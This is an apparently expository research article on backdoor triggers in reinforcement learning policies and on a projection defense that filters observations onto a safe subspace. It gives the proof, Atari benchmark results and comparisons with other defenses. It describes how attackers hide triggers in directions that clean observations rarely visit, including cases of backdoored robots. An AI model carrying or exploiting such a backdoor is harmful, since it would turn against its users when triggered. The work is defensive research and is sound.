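# Removing backdoor triggers from reinforcement learning policies by projecting observations onto a safe subspace

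## Backdoored policies and what the defender is assumed to have

Reinforcement learning trains software to make sequences of decisions, such as the moves in a video game or the steering of a car. Training produces a policy, usually a neural network, that chooses an action based on what the software observes. A backdoor policy acts well in normal use, but somebody has trained it to act harmfully when a particular change, the trigger, appears in its observations. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to use such a policy without changing the network. Their defense filters the policy's observations, keeping only the directions in which observations vary when no trigger is present. They also proved a limit on how much performance the filtered policy can lose, assuming a particular kind of attacker and a defender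 with particular resources.

### Agents, rewards and value

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) explains the standard vocabulary at length. At each time step, an agent picks an action, and its environment moves from one state to another and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent generally does not see the state itself but gets an observation, which may be partial or noisy. For example, a robot in a maze sees only the corridor ahead.

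Bharti and colleagues work in a simpler setting, the Markov decision process, where the observation reveals the whole state and the next state depends only on the current state and action, possibly with some randomness. In a clean environment, where the defender is sure that no trigger appears, the observation and the state are therefore the same, and only the attacker can make them differ. A state is a list of D real numbers, the agent has a finite set of actions, and every reward lies between 0 and 1.

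Rewards that come later count for less. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its face value, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. The value of a policy is the discounted total that it earns on average:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The highest value a policy can have is 1/(1 − γ), which it reaches by collecting the maximum reward of 1 at every step. For γ = 0.99 this is 100, which is also roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent.

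### How a user comes to run a backdoor

Training a good policy can take more computing power than most users have. Bharti and colleagues expected many of them to use pretrained policies from parties they have no particular reason to trust. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* that people ordinarily take trained policies from public repositories such as Hugging Face and GitHub and check how well they perform, but rarely look at how they are built.

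A performance check will not find a backdoor. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever the stop sign carried a special sticker. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%. A user would have accepted it after testing it, because none of the test images had the sticker.

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) extended backdoor attacks to reinforcement learning. The attacker wants a policy that earns about as much reward as an honestly trained one in a clean environment, and as little as possible once the trigger appears. On Atari games, the attack achieved both by tampering with as little as 0.025% of the training data. An attacker can also implant a backdoor without access to training, as Vyas and colleagues did by altering the network weights of finished policies.

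Bharti and colleagues' paper gives the example of a policy that drives a car normally until an attacker puts a special sticker in view of the camera, and then crashes the car. Researchers now study similar attacks on robots that run on large vision-language models. In *BEAT* (2025), an attacker posts a doctored policy on a public hub, and users download it after seeing that it handles standard tasks well. If the robot sees a knife while cleaning a room, it may pick it up and put it on the sofa. *TMT* (2026) illustrates several such attacks on a simulated robot whose job is to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket. In one of them, a white patch in the scene makes the robot move away from the objects.

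### The published policy and the secret trigger function

In the formal model the attacker prepares two things. One is the backdoor policy, written π†, which the attacker publishes. The other is a trigger function f, which the attacker keeps. At time t the environment is in state sₜ, and the attacker adds a trigger to it, so that the agent observes

sₜ† = sₜ + f(s₀, …, sₜ)

The agent then chooses its action by applying π† to this altered observation. The environment, however, computes the reward and the next state from the true state sₜ and the chosen action. The sticker does not move the car. It changes what the policy takes in, and the policy moves the car. All of the attacker's influence on the agent's value therefore runs through the choice of actions. (The model suits a patch on a camera image better than an object the agent could bump into or pick up, since such an object changes the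 true state as well.)

The trigger function f may depend on the whole history of states, and an output of zero means no trigger. The attacker can therefore use different stickers at different times, or wait to use one until the car is travelling fast in heavy traffic.

### The safe subspace and its complement

To stay hidden, the attacker needs parts of the observation space that the policy never visits in normal use. Bharti and colleagues describe those parts through the covariance of clean states. They start from an optimal policy π* running in the clean environment and weight each state by how often the policy visits it, with early visits counting for more, in line with the discount factor. Taking the average state to be zero, which keeps the algebra tidy and costs nothing essential, they define the covariance matrix

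Σ = E[s sᵀ]

The covariance matrix of clean states is a D-by-D table whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of the i-th and j-th numbers in the state. Its eigenvectors u₁, …, u_D are perpendicular directions, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of clean states along uᵢ. The safe subspace E is the span of the first d eigenvectors, the directions in which clean observations vary most. Its complement, E⊥, is the span of the rest, in which they vary little or not at all. Projection onto E keeps the part of an observation that lies in E and discards the part in E⊥.

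Suppose, for example, that an observation consists of three unrelated sensor readings with variances of 4, 1 and 0, and that the third sensor always reads zero. With d = 2, the safe subspace is the plane of the first two sensors and the complement is the axis of the third. An attacker who changes the clean observation (2, −1, 0) to (2, −1, 5) has put the trigger entirely in the complement.

A direction can also combine several sensors. If two sensors always agree, each may vary widely while the difference between them never varies, so a trigger that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount also lies in the complement. For images, a direction can be a weighted combination of thousands of pixels.

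### What the assumptions rule out

The backdoor policy must match the optimal policy π* on every state that π* reaches in the clean environment. On other states it may do anything, within a smoothness limit described below. This is an idealization, since no trained network is exactly optimal, but it captures the user's problem that no amount of testing without the trigger will reveal anything wrong.

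Bharti and colleagues assume two things about the clean states. The first is that they are sub-Gaussian, meaning that in any direction the chance of an extreme value falls off at least as fast as under a bell curve, on a scale set by a constant K. This excludes environments in which a few rare and enormous observations account for most of the variance, where a modest sample could give the defender a badly wrong estimate of which directions vary. The second is that the part of a clean state in the complement never exceeds some fixed length C₀. This helps the attacker, who can put harmful behavior beyond C₀, where no clean test will reach it.

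The smoothness limit applies to the policy everywhere. For any observation s, write π†(s) for the list of probabilities that the policy gives to the available actions. The policy is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of observations,

‖π†(s) − π†(s′)‖₁ ≤ L ‖s − s′‖₂

The left side adds up the absolute changes in the action probabilities, and the right side is L times the ordinary distance between the two observations. The inequality rules out a policy whose behavior flips over an arbitrarily small change in the observation.

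It also sets a minimum size for some triggers. Suppose the policy is certain to go left at s and certain to go right at s + f. The action probabilities are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their absolute differences add up to 2. The inequality becomes 2 ≤ L‖f‖, so the trigger must have length at least 2/L. An attacker who shifts only a fraction p of the probability from one action to another needs a trigger of length at least 2p/L.

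The protection this gives depends on L. At L = 0.5, a complete switch requires a trigger of length 4, while at L = 1,000, a length of 0.002 may be enough. Bharti and colleagues reasonably argue that neural networks trained in the usual way are Lipschitz, but L can still be large.

The defense depends most on the subspace trigger assumption, which says that every trigger lies wholly in the complement of the safe subspace. Without it, an attacker could change one ordinary observation into another, and the agent would take a sensible action for a scene it was not in. Real attackers may not use triggers that satisfy this assumption. A sticker on a busy street may well violate it, because every patch of the camera image is changing anyway.

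Finally, triggered observations must have an average length of at most B at every time step, whatever policy the agent follows. The average is over repeated runs of the environment, so the attacker may still inject a huge trigger at a given step if it does so in few enough runs. The bound matters because the defender can only estimate the safe subspace, and a small error in that estimate can do more harm when the observation is larger.

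### One triggered step in a toy environment

Bharti and colleagues illustrate the attack with a tiny decision process whose states are points in a plane. The reachable states lie on the horizontal axis, which is the safe subspace, and the vertical direction is the complement. The agent always starts at a state called F and can go left or right. Going left pays nothing at first. From then on the agent can collect a reward of 1 at every step, so its return is

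0 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

Going right from F pays 1 immediately and leads to a state called G, after which the agent earns nothing more.

The agent never reaches the points above the axis in the clean environment, and the attacker has used them to store the backdoor. One of these points, B, is directly above F, and the policy goes right there. B is far enough from F that the Lipschitz condition allows the policy to switch actions completely between them. When an episode begins, the attacker adds a vertical trigger to F, so the agent observes B and goes right. Its true state is still F, so it lands in G.

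That single step determines the outcome, so the attacker need not do anything further. The agent gets a return of 1 when it could have had 99 with γ = 0.99, or 9 with γ = 0.9. The two routes give the same return at γ = 0.5, and the loss grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

At the moment of the attack, the agent receives a reward of 1 instead of the 0 it would otherwise have received, so someone watching for a sudden drop would see nothing wrong. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason why defenses based on reward anomalies miss attacks: rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active.

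When a backdoored image classifier mislabels a stop sign, the error counts once and doesn't affect which image comes next. A policy's action helps to decide which states the agent will meet next, so one wrong action can reduce the reward at every later step, even if the policy behaves perfectly from then on. Counting wrong actions would rate the attack on the toy environment as a single mistake, so a useful guarantee for reinforcement learning has to limit the loss of value over the whole run.

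### What the defender has and lacks

The defender has the backdoor policy and can run it in a clean environment. Bharti and colleagues compare this to a buyer who does not trust a downloaded driving policy and test drives the car for a few days in an enclosed facility. The comparison makes the assumption seem a little more realistic than it is, because the model's clean and deployment environments are identical apart from the trigger, whereas an enclosed track may lack rain, crowds and other things that make observations vary on a public road. The theory also assumes that the defender knows the number d, which in practice has to be determined from the data.

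The defender lacks the resources to retrain the policy and does not know what the trigger looks like, when it will appear, or what it will make the agent do. The defender also does not need to examine or change the network's internals, because the defense changes only the policy's input.

Later work has kept much of this setup. Yu and colleagues assume a defender who can only download or outsource the final policy and cannot retrain it. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) assume a defender who has a clean environment but cannot see the attacker's training. However, they distinguish triggers that the attacker places in the observation from triggers that an opponent creates through its moves in a multiplayer game, and Bharti and colleagues' model covers only the first kind. An opponent who sets off a backdoor with a legal sequence of moves adds nothing to the observation that a filter could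 remove. Bharti and colleagues set this limit on their model themselves. They also named two limitations for future work to address, the need for clean interactions and the assumption that triggers stay in the complement of the safe subspace.

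## The projection algorithm and its guarantee

Bharti and colleagues' defender builds the filter before deployment and uses it during deployment.

### The algorithm

Before deployment, the defender takes four steps:

1. Run the backdoor policy π† in the clean environment for n episodes and keep one state from each, which gives s₁, …, sₙ.
2. Compute the empirical covariance matrix, Σₙ = (s₁s₁ᵀ + … + sₙsₙᵀ)/n.
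3. Find its eigenvectors û₁, …, û_D, ordered from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.
4. Keep the first d. Their span, Eₙ, is the estimate of the safe subspace E, and the matrix û₁û₁ᵀ + … + û_dû_dᵀ projects any observation onto it.

During deployment, the defender multiplies each observation by that matrix and passes the result to π†. The sanitized policy is π† with this filter in front of it. The defender cannot tell which observations carry a trigger, so the filter applies to all of them. Co-author Zhu (2024) stresses this in the slides on the method in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning*.

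The defender keeps only one state per episode because the theory requires independent samples, and neighboring frames of a game are nearly identical. The samples should also follow the discounted weighting that defines the true covariance Σ. The defender can do this by stopping each episode with probability 1 − γ after every state and keeping the last state reached. With γ = 0.99, such an episode visits 100 states on average.

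The formula for Σₙ assumes that the average state is zero, which is false for raw pixel values. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same filter to policies that control mobile phone networks, subtracts the average clean observation before projecting and adds it back afterward.

The defender must also choose d, the number of eigenvectors to keep. If d is too small, the filter discards information that the policy needs, but if it is too large, the filter keeps directions that an attacker can use. In their tests, Bharti and colleagues kept every eigenvector with an eigenvalue of at least 10⁻¹⁰.

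### An example in the plane

Suppose observations are points in a plane and the safe subspace is the horizontal axis. The true state is (3, 0.1), and the attacker adds the trigger (0, 5). Without a defense, the policy acts on (3, 5.1). The filter sets the vertical coordinate to zero, so the sanitized policy acts on (3, 0).

The projection removes the trigger, but it also removes the 0.1 that belonged to the clean state. If the policy's Lipschitz constant L is 0.5, losing 0.1 can change the action probabilities by at most 0.05 in total, which moves at most 2.5% of the probability from one action to another. The trigger had length 5, which is enough to move all of it.

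Now suppose the defender's estimate of the horizontal axis is off by one degree. The filtered observation is then about 0.10 away from (3, 0), mostly because the projection fails to remove a little of the trigger. With a trigger of length 500, the same error would put the observation about 8.7 away.

### Computing cost

The algorithm finds the eigenvectors once, which takes on the order of D³ operations. Each projection takes on the order of D², so the total for T steps of deployment is O(D³ + T·D²). In Breakout, one of the two Atari games in Bharti and colleagues' tests, each observation is four 84-by-84 images, so D = 28,224, D³ is about 2 × 10¹³, and D² is about 8 × 10⁸. The published total leaves out the roughly n·D² operations needed to build Σₙ, which exceed D³ when n is larger than D.

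Uddin and colleagues reduce the computation per step to order D·d by not forming the full projection matrix. They multiply the observation by the d eigenvectors to get d coordinates and rebuild the observation from those. With their D = 160 and d = 20, this takes 6,400 multiplications instead of 25,600. This method would not help in Breakout, where d is about 20,000 and the two smaller matrix products together take more multiplications than the single large one.

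### Theorem 4

Bharti and colleagues' main result, Theorem 4, limits how much value the sanitized policy can lose while under attack. Write V* for the value of the optimal policy in the clean environment and V_san for the value of the sanitized policy in the triggered one. Under the assumptions on the clean states, the policy and the triggers, and with a positive eigengap, if

n ≥ C · d B² L² K⁴ ‖Σ‖² / (δ*² (1 − γ)⁴ ε²) · (D + log(2/δ))

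then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V* − V_san ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | number of independent clean samples |
| D, d | dimensions of the observation space and of the safe subspace |
| γ | discount factor |
| L | Lipschitz constant of the backdoor policy |
| B | limit on the average length of a triggered observation |
| K | sub-Gaussian constant of the clean states |
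| λᵢ | i-th largest eigenvalue of the clean covariance matrix Σ |
| ‖Σ‖ | largest eigenvalue, λ₁ |
| δ* | eigengap, λ_d − λ_{d+1} |
| ε | estimation error that the defender is willing to accept |
| δ | accepted probability that the guarantee fails |
| C | a fixed constant, which the theorem leaves unspecified |

The first term of the bound is the approximation error, which comes from discarding clean information outside the safe subspace. More samples cannot reduce it, but it is zero if clean states vary only within that subspace. The second term, ε, is the estimation error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

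The probability 1 − δ is only over the random draw of clean samples. If those samples give a good estimate of E, the bound holds for every trigger function that meets the assumptions, including one that the attacker designs after seeing the defender's filter.

Bharti and colleagues' abstract shortens the sample rate to O(D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²)), omitting the factor d, the eigengap, and the constants B, L, K and ‖Σ‖. Uddin and colleagues include the eigengap when they restate the rate, but they also omit d.

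### The proof: clean information lost

The proof introduces a third policy, which filters observations with the true safe subspace E instead of the estimate Eₙ. No defender has this policy, but it divides the total loss into three parts:

- the value that π† loses in the clean environment when it gets observations projected onto E
- the further loss when triggers appear and the filter still uses E
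- the further loss when the filter uses Eₙ instead of E

For the first part, Bharti and colleagues use the performance difference lemma, a standard identity for comparing two policies π and π′:

V(π) − V(π′) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[Q′(s, π) − Q′(s, π′)]

Here Q′(s, π) is the value of letting π choose the action in state s and following π′ from then on. The average runs over the states that π visits. The filtered policy may choose slightly different actions and drift into states that the original policy rarely reaches. The lemma accounts for this drift through Q′, so the proof needs statistics only for the clean states that π† visits.

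Let π be π†, and let π′ be the same policy with its input passed through the true filter. Since Q′ is at most 1/(1 − γ), the difference inside the average is at most the total change in the action probabilities times 1/(1 − γ). By the Lipschitz condition, that change is at most L times the length of the discarded part of s. The average squared length is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, and the average length is at most the square root of that sum. Combining these bounds gives the first term of the theorem.

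One factor of 1/(1 − γ) therefore comes from adding up errors over many steps, and the other from the possibility that a single wrong action loses all the reward that would have followed.

The guarantee needs the Lipschitz condition because a projected clean state, such as (3, 0), may be one that the policy never meets in normal use, and the attacker could have planted harmful behavior there. Without the condition, nothing ensures that the policy acts at (3, 0) much as it does at (3, 0.1).

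### The proof: the trigger's effect

The second part of the loss is exactly zero. Projection is linear, and every trigger f lies in the complement, so

Proj(s + f) = Proj(s) + Proj(f) = Proj(s)

With the true filter in place, the policy receives the same input whether or not the trigger is present, so it gives each action the same probability in every state and its value does not change. This step requires the subspace trigger assumption to hold in full, but no smoothness or limit on the trigger's size or timing. The assumption is needed because the filter passes on any part of f that lies in E.

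### The proof: an imperfect estimate

The third part compares the filters for E and Eₙ while the attacker is active. Since the trigger may depend on the whole history, so may the agent's choices, and Bharti and colleagues prove a version of the performance difference lemma that covers this case. The same reasoning as before then limits the loss to

B L/(1 − γ)² · ‖Proj_E − Proj_Eₙ‖

The last factor is the largest error the wrong filter can make on an observation of length 1. In the plane, it is the sine of the angle between the two axes, which is 0.017 for an angle of one degree.

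The remaining task is to show that enough samples make this factor small. Bharti and colleagues first relate the error in the subspace to the error in the covariance matrix. They use a version of the Davis–Kahan theorem from Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*. The classical theorem requires a gap between true and estimated eigenvalues, whereas this version needs only a gap between the true ones. It gives

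‖sin Θ‖_F ≤ 2√d ‖Σₙ − Σ‖/δ*

The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared sines of the d angles between E and Eₙ.

The eigengap is in the denominator because directions with almost equal variance are hard to tell apart. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives an example in which the variances along two axes are 1.001 and 0.999. Errors of 0.001 in the entries of the covariance matrix can then turn the leading eigenvector by 45 degrees. A filter that kept only that direction would let through 71% of the length of a trigger along the second axis.

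The last ingredient is a standard result on covariance estimation. With probability at least 1 − δ, and once n is well above D,

‖Σₙ − Σ‖ ≤ C K² ‖Σ‖ √((D + log(2/δ))/n)

Substituting this into the previous two bounds, setting the result equal to ε and solving for n gives the threshold in Theorem 4. Solving for n requires squaring, so √d becomes d and the eigengap, L and B appear squared.

### Two savings in the sample threshold

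The factor d is avoidable. The loss depends only on the largest angle between E and Eₙ, because, as *Spectral Methods for Data Science* shows, the sine of that angle equals ‖Proj_E − Proj_Eₙ‖. Bharti and colleagues instead bound all d angles together, which costs them the √d. A lemma in *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) bounds the largest angle directly:

sin Θ ≤ 2‖Σₙ − Σ‖/δ*

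Using this in the published proof removes d from the threshold. The abstract was therefore right to leave d out of the rate, although the proof as published does not establish that rate.

The factor D can often shrink too. Covariance estimation often depends on the effective rank, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, instead of the full dimension, a point that Chen and Sanz-Alonso (2026) describe as now standard in *Concentration Inequalities for Sample Cross-Covariances*. Three uncorrelated sensors with variances of 4, 1 and 0 have an effective rank of 1.25. Images in which a few patterns account for most of the variation could have an effective rank far below their number of pixels.

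### How much the bound guarantees

With γ = 0.99, no policy can have a value above 100, so a bound of 100 or more on the loss is true of any policy at all. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. The approximation term is therefore informative only if

L · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) < 0.01

Suppose the vertical coordinate in the planar example has a standard deviation of 0.1 and L is 0.5. The term is then 500, five times the highest possible value. With γ = 0.9, the term is 5, half the highest possible value of 10.

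Real losses may be much smaller, since the proof assumes that any shift in the action probabilities could lose the agent all its future reward. In most games, a slightly misplaced paddle loses no reward. Uddin and colleagues' tests also suggest that the term overstates the loss. As they raised d from 4 to 80, the clean energy that their filter discarded fell from 42.5 to 0.69, but the sanitized policy's return was already stable from a d of about 10.

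A user would also struggle to evaluate the bound, because L is hard to determine for a large network. Most policy networks end with a softmax, a function that turns action scores into probabilities. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that a change in the scores changes the probabilities by at most half as much, if both changes are measured in the same norm. Multiplying the scores by a factor to make the policy more decisive raises this limit in proportion. On CartPole, a simple balancing task, a factor of 4 gave a measured constant of 1.9996 against a limit of 2. The layers before the softmax can increase L far more. A policy that always takes the highest-scoring action has no finite L if observations can come arbitrarily close to a tie for the highest score.

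The sample threshold is even further from practical use. Set C, B, L, K, ‖Σ‖ and δ* all to 1, purely for illustration, and accept an estimation error of ε = 10, a tenth of the highest possible value. With Breakout's D of 28,224 and d of about 20,000, and ignoring the small logarithm, the threshold is

20,000 × 28,224/(0.01⁴ × 10²) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁴ samples

Collecting that many episodes at one per second would take about 18 million years. Without the avoidable factor d, the threshold is about 2.8 × 10¹⁰ episodes, which would take roughly 900 years to collect.

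Setting the eigengap to 1 may also be generous. The eigengap cannot exceed λ_d, and with a cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰, λ_d can be close to 10⁻¹⁰. An eigengap of that size would make the threshold 10²⁰ times larger.

But a tiny eigengap is harmless if clean states have no variance in the complement. Every clean sample then lies in E, so any d linearly independent samples span E and the estimate is exact. With fewer samples, a defender who keeps only directions with nonzero eigenvalues still removes the whole trigger, and loses only the clean information that the samples have not yet covered. For d = 20,000, an exact estimate needs at least 20,000 Breakout samples, a minimum far below 5.6 × 10¹⁴.

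## Results on Atari games

Bharti and colleagues tested the filter on two Atari games, Boxing and Breakout. They first trained a backdoor policy for each game by tampering with the rewards, much as Kiourti and colleagues had done. They then built the filter from clean play and measured how much of each policy's score it restored when the trigger appeared.

### The two games and their triggers

The Boxing agent reads eight bytes of the game's memory, not the screen, at each of the last four time steps. This gives it 32 numbers between 0 and 255, which it uses to choose among 18 combinations of moves and punches. One of the eight bytes is unused and is always zero in clean play. The trigger sets one entry for that byte, the 28th of the 32 numbers, to 255. The backdoor policy then makes the agent walk up to the opponent and take repeated punches without fighting back.

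In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to keep a ball in play and knock out bricks. The agent sees the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and can move left, move right or stay still. The trigger is a 6-by-6-pixel square near the top left of the arena. When it appears, the agent stops moving and quickly loses its lives.

For each number of clean samples n, Bharti and colleagues ran four independent trials and averaged the returns of five episodes in each. They tried values of n from 1 to 24 in Boxing and from 2,048 to 36,864 in Breakout. They published the results only as graphs, with scales that run from about −60 to 60 points in Boxing and from 0 to 500 in Breakout. In both games, the trigger ruins the unprotected policy's score, while the sanitized policy does better as n grows. With enough samples, the sanitized policy scores about as well under attack as the original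 policy does in clean play.

Twenty episodes per setting is a small sample, but it is enough to roughly support that conclusion. In a later Breakout test by Yu and colleagues, single-episode scores averaged 445 with a standard deviation of about 125, which gives an average over 20 episodes a standard error of about 28 points. The 2022 test could therefore have missed a 5% loss in score, but it is very unlikely to have missed a 50% loss.

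### Why more samples helped

In Boxing, the filter needs only one sample to remove the trigger. The trigger is nonzero only in the 28th position, where every clean state is zero, so it is orthogonal to every clean sample. The eigenvectors that the filter keeps are weighted combinations of these samples, so they are also orthogonal to the trigger, and projecting onto them removes it completely.

A small example shows why the defender needs more than one clean sample. Suppose a state has three numbers, the third is always zero in clean play, and the trigger adds 255 to it. If the defender has only the clean sample (3, 1, 0), the filter projects observations onto the line through that point and the origin. When the true state is (1, 2, 0), the agent observes (1, 2, 255), and the filter turns this into (1.5, 0.5, 0). This removes the trigger, but the policy now acts on the wrong state. If the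 defender adds a second clean sample, such as (1, 1, 0), the filter projects onto the plane where the third number is zero and returns (1, 2, 0) exactly.

Clean Boxing states vary in 24 directions, so the defender needs at least 24 samples to preserve all the information in them. The improvement from n = 1 to n = 24 therefore comes from restoring that information.

Uddin and colleagues found something similar in their mobile-network data. They cut the number of clean samples from 2,048 to 8, and the filter still recovered all of the return lost to the attack. However, they constructed these triggers to lie in the complement of the safe subspace. Their agent also has only two actions, one of which always incurs a penalty, so it may need less information to act well than an agent playing Breakout.

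The argument for Boxing applies exactly to Breakout only if the pixels under the square never change in clean play, which may not hold because the ball can sometimes reach the top of the arena. Still, the filter removes the square in the example frame that Bharti and colleagues show. Breakout also needs far more samples than Boxing. Its clean screens vary in about 20,000 directions, and 2,048 samples, the low end of the range, can cover only about a tenth of them. With that few samples, the filter discards much of the game along with the trigger.

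Each independent sample takes a whole clean episode, so the largest sample size in the range would require 36,864 games of Breakout. Bharti and colleagues found that roughly 2n correlated samples, which can come from the same episodes, worked as well as n independent ones. To cover 20,000 directions, a defender might need about 40,000 states, which 20 episodes of 2,000 steps could supply. Both sample counts are far below the theorem's threshold.

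### Choosing the number of dimensions

Bharti and colleagues chose d from the eigenvalues of the clean covariance matrix. They used 40 samples in Boxing and 32,768 in Breakout, and the eigenvalues drop sharply after 24 dimensions in Boxing and near 20,000 in Breakout. On their graphs, the logarithms of the eigenvalues fall to about −30 in Boxing and −150 in Breakout, which means the smallest eigenvalues are zero apart from rounding error. Their cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰ separates the directions with these eigenvalues from the ones in which the clean samples vary.

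They then tried other values of d. The sanitized policy scored lower under attack when d was below the drop, because the filter discarded too much of the observation, and when d was above it, because the filter let the trigger through. At d = 32 in Boxing or d = 28,224 in Breakout, the filter keeps the whole observation and has no effect.

A real defender doesn't have the trigger, so they cannot repeat this check and have to rely on the eigenvalues. The two Atari games are a favorable case for this because they have no pixel noise. A camera adds a little noise to every pixel, so the eigenvalues computed from its images would probably decline without a clear drop to zero.

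The rule for finding the drop also matters. Uddin and colleagues' formula places d at the largest difference between neighboring singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. If the singular values are 3, 1 and 0, this rule keeps one direction and discards another that varies in clean play, whereas Bharti and colleagues' cut-off keeps both. (In their main tests, Uddin and colleagues simply set d to 20.)

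*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) reports the same pattern for a square trigger in Breakout, described there as 3 by 3 pixels. With 32,768 samples and about 20,000 dimensions, the filter removed the square and the sanitized policy kept its performance. However, the filter did not remove a second trigger, a missing tile in the wall of bricks.

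### The BehaviorGuard comparison

Bharti and colleagues' graphs of score against sample size show the sanitized policy only under attack, so they do not show how the filter affects the score when there is no attack. In May 2026, Yu and colleagues measured scores with and without an attack when they compared their defense, BehaviorGuard, with seven others, including the projection method, which they label PD. Their attacker puts a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the upper left corner of the screen, and each score is an average over 1,000 rounds.

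Of the other defenses, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and STRIP come from work on image classifiers. BIRD and SHINE (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) are specific to reinforcement learning and retrain the policy after reconstructing the trigger. Direct retraining continues to train the policy, and BehaviorGuard corrects suspicious actions as the policy runs.

| Defense | Breakout, clean | Breakout, triggered | Space Invaders, clean | Space Invaders, triggered | Seaquest, clean | Seaquest, triggered |
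|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445.3 | 33.1 | 722.2 | 114.1 | 1,662.8 | 141.2 |
| Projection (PD) | 212.2 | 220.7 | 281.8 | 428.9 | 901.5 | 825.1 |
| Direct retraining | 435.1 | 309.0 | 762.1 | 752.0 | – | – |
| Neural Cleanse | 252.5 | 23.2 | 317.8 | 396.7 | – | – |
| FeatureRE | 450.1 | 31.0 | 741.8 | 509.5 | – | – |
| STRIP | 476.8 | 444.6 | 707.3 | 796.2 | – | – |
| BIRD | 478.2 | 404.0 | 626.3 | 653.2 | 1,684.1 | 1,630.8 |
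| SHINE | 505.5 | 570.9 | 880.1 | 951.5 | – | – |
| BehaviorGuard | 465.2 | 517.8 | 775.1 | 783.2 | 1,672.8 | 1,656.1 |

In Breakout, the policy with projection scores almost the same with the trigger as without it, so the projection blocks the attack. But both scores are about half of what the policy earns with no defense and no trigger. The loss must come from the projection, which alters every observation, even those without a trigger. Yu and colleagues give the same explanation.

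This filter raises the average Breakout score only if the attacker triggers more than about 55% of the games, because it loses 233 points in each clean game and gains 188 in each triggered one. A user who fears a crash more than a low score might still accept a lower average score.

The results for the other two games are harder to interpret. If the filter removed the trigger completely, the filtered policy would score the same with and without the trigger. In Seaquest, the trigger still lowers the filtered policy's score by about 8%. In Space Invaders, the filtered policy scores about 50% higher with the trigger than without it. These gaps are too large to be chance over 1,000 rounds, given the variation that Yu and colleagues report. Part of the trigger may have passed through the filter and changed the policy's behavior.

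The projection method has the lowest clean score of any defense in Breakout and Space Invaders. Some of the other defenses have the advantage of being able to retrain the policy, which Bharti and colleagues' defender cannot do. But BehaviorGuard does not retrain the policy either, and it scores more than twice as high as the projection method in Breakout when the trigger is present.

### A possible shortage of clean samples

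Yu and colleagues may have given the filter too little clean data. In their timing test, they built it from only 10 episodes of at most 2,000 steps each, for a total of at most 20,000 states. These states are correlated, and by Bharti and colleagues' rule of thumb, a Breakout filter would need about twice as many. Too few samples would also produce the Breakout results, where the trigger has no effect but the policy plays badly.

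Yu and colleagues describe the 10 episodes as part of the method's standard workflow, which suggests that they also used 10 for the scores. But they state this number only for the timing test, and they don't give the number of samples behind the scores in the main text or the supplement. Their table is therefore good evidence that this defense can halve the clean score, but weak evidence that such a loss is unavoidable.

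Yuan and colleagues got an even worse result for the projection method in Breakout. In an appendix, they compared it with SHINE on the same backdoored agent, giving the projection method access to the clean environment it needs. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent averaged 28.63 points with SHINE and 2.5 with the projection. With no defense, it had averaged 16.40 in the environment where triggers appeared and 22.33 in the clean one. The scores are much lower than in the other tests because they ended each round after 2,000 steps.

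The filter must have damaged the observations badly to produce a score of 2.5, because the undefended agent faced the same trigger and did much better. Yuan and colleagues used the official code with its default settings, tried several cut-offs for the singular values and reported the best result, so a single bad choice of d is unlikely to be the cause. They do not say how many clean samples they used.

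Both unfavorable comparisons came from researchers promoting their own defenses, who had less reason to make the projection method work well. Bharti and colleagues had the opposite incentive. Testing the method with different numbers of clean samples, and reporting clean and triggered scores for each, would show which account is right. This would require little beyond computing time.

### Running time

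That computing time is considerable. On one modern graphics card, an RTX 5090, Yu and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes with each defense:

| Defense | Preparation | 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.75 minutes |
| Projection (PD) | 0.93 hours | 1.29 hours |
| BIRD | 1.33 hours | 13.76 minutes |
| SHINE | 6.75 hours | 13.60 minutes |
| BehaviorGuard | 18.81 minutes | 16.22 minutes |

The filter made play five to six times slower. In Breakout, the projection matrix takes up 3.2 gigabytes at ordinary precision. Collecting the clean data takes very little of the preparation time, since 10 episodes take about 8 seconds without the filter. The rest presumably goes to computing the covariance matrix and its eigenvectors.

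SHINE and BIRD take longer to prepare than the projection method but do not slow the policy afterward. At these speeds, the projection method's total time would exceed BIRD's after about 380 episodes and SHINE's after about 5,500. Hardware greatly affects these times. Yuan and colleagues reported 12 hours to find the trigger and 5 hours to retrain on an older graphics card, compared with 4.80 and 1.95 hours in Yu and colleagues' test.

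Vyas and colleagues reported a far longer time for the projection method in their 2024 Breakout experiments. It ran for several days, longer than the agent had taken to train. That would undermine the reason for using it, since the method is intended for users who lack the resources to retrain. Vyas and colleagues do not break the time down, but their experiments covered many sample sizes and values of d, and a user would need to build only one filter. At the speed Yu and colleagues measured without a defense, playing 32,768 episodes to collect one independent sample from each would take about seven and a half hours.

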